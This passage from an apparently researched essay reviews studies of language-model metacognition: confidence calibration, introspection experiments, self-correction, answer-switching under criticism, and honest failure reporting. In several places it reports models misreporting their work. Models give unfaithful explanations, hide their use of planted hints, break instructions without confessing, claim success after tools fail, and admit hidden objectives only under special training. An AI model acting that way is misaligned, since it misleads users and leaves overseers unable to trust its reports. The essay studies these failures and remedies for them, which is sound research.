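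Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this improvement may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the models stated it in words before training and the researchers read it from the probe afterwards. The network could also no longer answer questions with the added weights in place. The training therefore produced something like a separate evaluator made from the model, rather than a model that can both answer questions and check whether it knows the answers.

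Whether the examiner's predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled those in training, the predictions followed accuracy. For one Qwen model, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the same kind of training gave the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on questions about science or medicine.

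The same held for individual questions. The less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. Models learned to follow consistency early in training. Later, they learned how accurate answers to particular kinds of questions were, but this knowledge did not carry over to distant topics.

A signal that tracks consistency catches many errors, because a model that lacks an answer often spreads its probability over several options. But it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. In the table, the firm mistake and the firm correct answer have the same consistency, so the signal rates both equally high. On the medical questions, the trained Qwen model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

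People have a similar problem. Steyvers and Peters describe Koriat's theory that people become confident when the possible answers that come to mind agree. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they had seen followed how consistent their responses were more closely than how accurate they were. For example, a doctor whose textbook was wrong about a drug would give the same wrong dose each time without doubting it.

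Yax and colleagues call using consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model draws on a property of its own state. They call knowing which topics the model does well on "third-person", because an observer could learn the same thing from its results. To rule out that the probe was just copying the probabilities at the network's output, they moved it to the middle of the network. The probe still tracked consistency there, though it mostly stopped tracking accuracy. This suggests that the signal forms well before the answer does. But they did not check whether a different model could predict the same consistency from the question alone. Without that comparison, the result shows that models can learn to use a signal about their own uncertainty, but not that they have privileged access to it.

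### Familiar names

Even without special training, a model's internal activity can affect whether it answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for declining to answer that seemed to be active by default. Features that mark a name as familiar switched these off. The model therefore answered that Michael Jordan played basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers turned up the familiarity features for Batkin, the model made up an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found features with a similar function in other models.

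These features do some of what Cash and Oppenheimer wanted a feeling to do. They depend on what the model has learned, and they stop it from answering when it does not recognise the name. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it was asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the features for declining, although the model did not know the answer.

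Psychologists have found that people can also seem to have insight into their own memory when they are actually judging how familiar a question is. Familiarity may also explain much of what Ashuach and colleagues measured, because their classifiers kept much of their accuracy when factual questions were reduced to their names and nouns.

### Noticing an inserted concept

An outside observer can partly judge what a model is familiar with, because anyone can guess that more models have been trained on text about Michael Jordan than about Michael Batkin. To rule out such guesses, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept directly to the activations of Claude models, in experiments first published in 2025. He told each model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on some trials, then asked what it noticed. The prompt did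 not reveal which trials these were. The models sometimes noticed the addition and rarely reported one when there was none.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that these reports depended on the models' internal states. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires what they call second-order computation, in which part of the model represents the model's states as states rather than merely responding to them. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would detect many insertions, but nobody would say it was examining its thoughts.

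In Anthropic's experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd without identifying the oddity as internal. Singh and colleagues could not test the same Claude models, so they repeated the experiment with open ones. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real insertions fairly well, with few false alarms, but they also reported an insertion on many of the trials where only the prompt had changed. When asked to choose between a change in the prompt, a change in the activations and no change, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of change apart.

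The mistake is understandable when the only options are an inserted thought or nothing, since the prompt had put an obsession into the conversation. The failure with three options is harder to excuse because the evidence was in the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that detecting insertions does not prove that models can introspect, though they do not rule it out. They conclude much the same about experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations, because a simple classifier that saw only the words of the input did at least as well.

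A general sense that something is odd is also useful, whatever its cause. In Cash and Oppenheimer's account, an expert who finds familiar work suddenly hard knows that she should stop and look, even though she does not yet know whether the problem lies in the material or in her own thinking. A model could do the same with a general detector of odd states, if its own errors triggered the detector. The experiments with inserted concepts do not test whether they would, because those concepts were not errors in the model's work.

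### Explaining how an answer came about

People can often ask an expert to explain an answer as well as to say how sure she is of it. A model's explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and traced two routes through the network. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out from 6 and 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they led to 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

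The explanation describes a correct way to add, one the model has read many times. But an outsider would have guessed the same thing, so the explanation is not evidence that the model has access to its own calculation. In training, the model learned to write explanations from human ones. It developed its own way of adding because that way produced correct answers, and nothing in training required its explanations to match it.

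Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain themselves in the same way. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they attributed their choice to the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' guesses, much as Binder compared one model with another, and found that the explanations were often no more accurate. They concluded that people had relied on common beliefs about why anyone would act that way.

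Language models can make almost the same mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer always came first in the prompt's worked examples. Models tended to choose the first option but usually gave other reasons for their choice. In later tests, models used hints researchers had planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

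People can have some insight into their choices, despite Nisbett and Wilson's results. More recent experiments have found that people can often describe accurately how they chose between options with several measurable features, and can do so better than informed observers. Expert explanations are probably most reliable when the expert worked through explicit steps, as in a legal argument, and least reliable when she recognised the answer at once. The model's false account of how it adds belongs with the second kind, as does a cyclist's account of how he keeps his balance, which may also be mistaken.

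### Reporting how factors were weighed

Cash and Oppenheimer returned to self-knowledge with a task that has no right answers. In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several models chose between homes that differed in six ways, then said how much weight they had given to each. Researchers can estimate the weights that someone actually used from a series of choices. A standard method, logistic regression, assumes that the probability of choosing home A over home B is

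P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)))

where aₖ and bₖ are the homes' values for feature k, such as price or size, and wₖ is the weight on that feature. The closer the reported weights are to the estimated ones, the better the person or model knows how it chose.

GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's, but those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people's. These results, from researchers who had doubted that models could monitor themselves, suggest that the ability is recent.

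Human self-knowledge is a fairly low standard for models to meet. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* examined how parents choose schools and found that the correlation between the weights in their choices and their ratings of each factor's importance averaged only 0.39. If the parents had followed the weights they reported, about 16% of their choices would have been different.

A model could also report its weights accurately without introspection. Its report that price matters a great deal could be based on what matters to most buyers and happen to be true of the model as well. If its earlier choices were still in the conversation, it could infer the weights from them, as an observer would.

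*Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoids both problems. Researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using randomly generated weights, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. They then asked for the weights in a separate conversation, where the model could not see its choices. The models reported them fairly accurately. Training the models to report such weights also improved their reports about choices where they used their natural weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported and actual weights on those choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design, in which each fictional character has its own random weights and the model makes choices and reports weights in separate conversations.

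As Singh and colleagues note, these models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it. An adviser who knows that she always cares most about price can say so without recalling how she made any particular choice. Telling a client this is still useful, because the client can reply that the garden matters more. But knowing her usual priorities would not let the adviser detect a mistake in today's calculation.

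### Introspection or only a reliable signal

The accuracy of an expert's confidence usually matters more to a client than its source. If a second model can predict a first model's mistakes in mathematics as well as the first model's own activations can, a company could use the second model to estimate confidence in the first model's answers. The combined system would then detect errors without either model introspecting. Read strictly, Cash and Oppenheimer's requirement excludes this arrangement, because it requires experts to detect errors in their own thinking.

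But the strict reading would also count against some of the best human judges. Weather forecasters learned how reliable they were from their past results. In Yax and colleagues' terms, this is third-person knowledge, since anybody with the records could have learned the same thing. It would be odd to say that the forecasters lacked the self-monitoring of experts for that reason.

The source of confidence matters more on unfamiliar questions. The models that Yax and colleagues trained had learned where they did well, but this helped little on questions far from their training. There they relied on consistency, which misses mistakes that a model makes repeatedly. A hospital that had checked such a system's confidence on questions about surgery could not assume that it would work as well on questions about eyes. Human specialists can also misjudge their reliability outside their field, but they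 usually know where that field ends.

Token probabilities, output consistency and the familiarity of a name could all serve as cues to confidence in a model, as fluency does in people. According to Steyvers and Peters, measures based on token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence models state in words, so models seem to contain more information about their errors than their stated confidence conveys. Yax and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dharshan Kumaran, who found that stated confidence follows a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. If so, stated confidence may have the same weakness as output consistency, because a model can be fully committed to a wrong answer.

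Some models can act on such signals without putting them into words. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* borrows a method from animal research to test whether models use their confidence strategically. The evidence that they do is increasingly strong in leading models released since early 2024.

Of the things a model can be asked to rate, effort is closest to the human idea of fluency. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to reading people's emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with other things such as the effort the task had taken, its ability to do the task and how pleasant it had been. Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recall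 tasks. Ratings of pleasantness were of little use.

For the commercial models, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of about 10 percentage points in the area under the curve on standard tasks and 7 on hard ones. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several ratings for each model after seeing the results. Even so, effort came out ahead often enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

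Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect genuine introspection. A model might rate effort from how hard the question looks, or from the length and hesitations of the answer it has just written, and such ratings would still help a user. Researchers could test whether the ratings draw on anything more by showing the same question and answer to a second model and asking it how much effort the task had taken the first. If the second model's ratings predicted the first model's failures as well as the first model's own ratings did, those ratings would be no evidence of privileged access.

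## Finding their own mistakes and telling the user

The models in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment rated their effort because the researchers asked them to, and few clients would think to ask. Cash and Oppenheimer saw an important difference between people, who monitor their thinking all the time, and chatbots, which judged their own answers only when asked.

An expert who deals properly with a mistake takes four steps. An accountant, for example, notices that a total looks too high, finds an invoice she entered twice, corrects the total, and tells her client about the change. An expert or a model may manage the early steps and fail at a later one.

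### Oddities that nobody asked about

Cash and Oppenheimer described a dataset in which every participant gave the same response, and expected a chatbot to miss the problem. Many current models can run code, and one line is enough to show that a column contains only one value. It is harder for a model to check without being told to, and to treat the result as a problem.

Models do well at finding faults in data when someone tells them to look. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, planted faults in public tables, for instance by replacing some entries with a label that really meant "missing". They then asked six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, questions that directed them to the faults. The models answered 83.8% of these questions correctly.

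Posit (2026), a company that makes data analysis software, gives no such hint in its test bluffbench2. A model works through an ordinary analysis and then draws a plot that contains a realistic flaw. In one plot, some cholesterol values from a single study site lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing values with predictions. The model gets full credit for mentioning the flaw unprompted and half credit for mentioning it when asked what it sees. In July 2026, the best models scored only 16%.

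Posit attributes the low scores on the new test mainly to models' difficulty seeing the flaws in the plots, because they consistently mentioned flaws that were slightly more obvious. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch, 2026) reports that the best score on an earlier version, in which the plots plainly contradicted expectations, rose from 9% in March 2025 to 73% in June 2026. Posit believes an attentive analyst would do very well on the new test but reports no human scores.

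*Agon* (2026) describes a failure that closely resembles the dataset of identical answers. An autonomous research system ran 1,280 trials of a trained program and did not notice that the program never touched its target object. Every trial was reported as completing normally. A person who had watched a few of the trials would probably have stopped the experiment.

People also miss obvious anomalies when they are focused on another task. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025) describes an experiment in which Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students who had specific hypotheses to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than students who explored the data freely.

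*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) found a similar effect in four language models. Each read scan descriptions that mentioned a lung nodule and a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always reported the urgent finding when asked for all significant findings. But when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the urgent one 8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% of the time.

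The models could report the urgent finding, but they left it out because the request was narrow. A patient would expect a radiologist to mention a collapsed lung whatever the referral asked about, even if leaving it out could be called following instructions. Specialists sometimes fail in this way too. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma.

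### Correcting their own reasoning

Early evidence on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and improve their answers without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they stopped the review as soon as the model reached the correct answer, so the model didn't have to judge whether its answer was wrong.

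Gladys Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models had more trouble locating a mistake than correcting it. GPT-4 identified the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning only about half the time, though the mistakes were fairly obvious. Models could often fix a mistake when the researchers told them where it was.

Models may also treat a mistake differently depending on whose it seems to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. One of the simplest was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then calculated

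blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in own reply) / P(correct final answer | error in user's message)

which is 0 if the model recovers equally well in both cases, and 1 if it recovers only from the user's error. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length, the average was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%.

These models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected. Tsui traces the problem to post-training. In several common collections of training examples, the typical example contains no word that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", whereas such words are frequent in examples written by reasoning models. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies. Tsui also trained an ordinary model on about 5,300 examples written by reasoning models,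 few of them mathematical, and its blind spot on mathematics and other simple questions shrank by 76%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, without any training. This shows that the models could already correct such errors, but not that they had noticed them, since Tsui added the word, and only where there was an error. A model that reconsiders whenever it reads "Wait" might also abandon correct answers, as GPT-4 did in Huang's experiment.

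The headline figure also comes from errors that someone else had planted. When Tsui put models' own mistakes in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the information needed to recognize most of the others as mistakes. A model that has learned a false date will accept it whether it appears in a user's message or in the model's own answer.

People also overlook flaws in their own arguments that they would notice in someone else's. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) had participants solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. They later showed participants one of their own arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument. This gives experts a good reason to have a colleague check their work, even one who knows no more than they do.

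A model that notices an error may also misidentify its source. In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the word "the" with another word in a model's reply as the model was writing it. One Qwen model noticed the word "doormat" and took it for the user's typo. A larger one apologised for writing "rowboat", which it had not written, and its apology would have convinced a reader that it knew what had happened. These selected examples do not show how often such confusion occurs.

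### Changing an answer under criticism

When a user challenges an answer, a good expert would change her mind only as far as the challenge deserves. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, tested whether models do this. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could vary its advice freely.

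Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability c of being right, and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should become

(1 − a)·c / [(1 − a)·c + a·(1 − c)]

For a model that is 80% confident and an adviser that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence.

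The main model in the study, Gemma 3 12B, gave far too much weight to opposing advice. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in its original answer, then hid that answer from it before giving it advice. Opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which makes its advice worthless, the model switched answers more often than not unless its original confidence had been above about 77%. Advice that agreed with the model changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

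The model was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it. If the adviser offered no opinion, the model never changed the visible answer, and its confidence rose by about 20 percentage points although it had received no new information. Opposing advice made it switch 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. The model was not simply copying the answer it saw, because in an easy task where the researchers had replaced its answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer about three-quarters of the time.

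In an ordinary conversation, a model can see what it said before, so these two faults partly cancel. When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its final confidence was on average only about 9 points too high. But the faults can still cause a large error in a particular case. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B showed both faults too, though newer models may behave differently. The advice also came from another model, and a user's annoyance may have a stronger effect.

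Psychologists usually find that people give too little weight to advice, so human experts are more likely to be stubborn than to give way. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check the answer of a model that gives way too readily. The model may change a correct answer simply because the user questioned it.

### What gets lost between the model and the user

A model can contain information about a likely error that never appears in its reply. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, nine models answered about 2,500 questions from American medical licensing exams and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. They then compared how well the two measures separated right answers from wrong ones, using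 the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Stated confidence was nearly always above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. The best cut-off for token probability would have flagged 87% of GPT-4o's wrong answers for review, along with 21% of its right ones. The best cut-off for stated confidence would have flagged 74% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. These cut-offs would do somewhat worse on new questions, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose them knowing the correct answers.

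The method suits exams better than consultations. Each answer was a single letter, whereas the probability of a long reply depends partly on how many ways there are to phrase it. A reasoning model that has just argued for option B may also give the letter B a high probability, even if the argument was bad. Developers don't always make the probabilities available, which is why Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

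A language model learns to write about confidence from people's sentences about their own confidence, and next-token prediction doesn't make what it writes match its own probabilities. Post-training can widen this mismatch. Steyvers and Peters suggest that models avoid expressing uncertainty partly because people prefer answers without it, and developers train models on those preferences.

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva (2024) measured this gap in the wording of ordinary replies. They rated how decisively a reply put each claim, from 0 to 1, and estimated the model's internal confidence by checking how often its other answers to the same question agreed. For a reply with n claims,

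faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

If a model states without hedging that a bridge opened in 1932, but gives that year in only 60% of its attempts, its decisiveness is 1, its confidence is 0.6 and its faithfulness is 0.6. The models tested usually answered decisively even when their confidence was low. Asking them to express doubt produced more hedges, but the hedges often didn't match their confidence.

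Liu and colleagues report in their survey that models use more faithful wording when prompted to reflect on their own thinking. In *MetaFaith* (2025), some of the same researchers improved faithfulness by up to 61% with such prompts. But faithful wording can still be inaccurate. A model that gives the same wrong year every time can state it without hedging and get a perfect score for faithfulness.

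### How users read confidence

Users can misread even a faithful reply. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the answers' reliability. Longer explanations increased their trust without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

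The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" where it was low. People's estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Laypeople can therefore use a warning. Without one, they rely on features such as length, and a model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Steyvers and Peters note that people who don't know a subject are also worse at judging who does, so these users need the warning most.

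### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have not trained models to give more warnings because of how people score tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, it will score about 30 points by guessing every time, with about 70 wrong answers, and zero by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

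They propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a mistake costs three points, so a model whose chance of being right is p expects

p − 3·(1 − p)

from answering:

| Chance of being right | Expected score if it answers | Expected score if it declines | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.8 | 0 | Decline |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | Either |
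| 90% | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |

Under these rules, a model gains by declining to answer exactly when its chance of being right is below the threshold. To do this, it must be able to tell answers that are 30% likely to be right from those that are 90% likely. The medical study suggests that models often contain enough information to do this roughly. Kalai's argument also explains why stated confidence could stay poor for years while models improved at nearly everything else. Developers compete on scores, and few of those scores depended on how well a model stated its confidence.

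### Training for calibrated and candid reports

Developers can change the reward in training in much the same way. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and gave it the reward

o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, p, and its expected reward is then p². It therefore has no reason to give a wrong answer on purpose and be honest about it, as it might if the reward depended only on calibration. On a set of questions that require facts from several documents, training for right answers alone left an expected calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward the error was 0.03 and accuracy was about the same. The benefit carried over only partly to other kinds of question.

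Steyvers and Peters describe another approach, by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), which rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty to a listener. During training, a second model played the listener and decided whether to accept each answer. When people judged the answers instead, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the same model before training, and about as many right ones. This comes closer to what clients need because it tests whether the warning affects the listener's decision.

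A model may be able to detect that it ignored an instruction and still leave this out of its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate report on its work. The report covers what the answer should have achieved, whether it did so, and any doubts. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and admissions in it don't affect the reward for the answer.

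A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it said that it had not met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all responses, it understates how often the model failed to confess after breaking an instruction. For example, if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

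The model had apparently not recognised most of the faults that its confessions missed. Confessions therefore help a model report the faults it notices, but they can't replace noticing them. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and that the models then also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a separate set of weights to write the honest report. These weights are switched off while the model is answering, so training them cannot affect the answer.

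In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained 20 copies of a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The model could already admit failure before this training, and only the random numbers used in training differed between copies. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

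On average, the models reported failure almost as often after training (63%) as before (68%), so training did not teach them to hide it. But how often any one model reported failure depended largely on chance. In one test, Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from the same halfway point, and the final reporting rates still ranged from 11% to 88%. Penalising models for departing from the original model's behaviour on failed puzzles made reporting much more consistent, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. These experiments used small models and a narrow task. Larger models also varied widely in how often they reported failure, but they varied more in skill as well.

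A simpler remedy is to require a form. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, told six models in plain terms that a tool had failed, for instance that an attachment was missing, and checked whether their replies claimed success anyway:

| Instructions to the model | Replies that falsely claimed success | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 74.9% |
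| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The failure was already visible to these models, so they did not have to detect it. In the three models tested first, nearly all the false claims came from requests that demanded a choice between fixed options or asked the model to conceal the failure. Neutral requests produced almost none. Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tool worked, so the form might also make models report problems that don't exist. But the form costs little, and a company can use it without retraining the model.

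### Experts who keep quiet

Experts do not always tell others about mistakes they know they made, although Cash and Oppenheimer expect them to say how likely they are to be wrong. Albert Wu and colleagues (1991) asked 114 junior hospital doctors about their most significant mistake of the past year. Only 54% had discussed it with the senior doctor in charge, and 24% had told the patient or the family. The doctors had noticed their mistakes and could describe them in detail, but many had reasons to stay silent, such as shame and fear for their careers.

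Professions therefore check their members' work as well as relying on candour. Hospitals hold meetings to review deaths and complications, auditors check accounts, and programmers read each other's code. Some institutions also make it safer to admit mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional violations to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise those who report promptly. OpenAI's confessions use the same incentive, since the model is not penalised for an honest admission.

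A second model can do some of the checking that a colleague would do. In Shin's experiment, an independent model with an open-ended brief recovered every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. Tsui likewise suggests passing one model's output to another as if it came from outside. The second model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and models tend to do badly on the same questions. Two doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook can also share mistakes, but a hospital can usually find another doctor who didn't learn from it.

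Colleagues also learn over time who admits mistakes, and they watch the others more closely. Users can keep a similar record for a model, but Feng's results suggest that it may not apply to the next version. Retraining could change how often a model admits failure while barely changing its task scores, so a company would have to test for candour again with each release.
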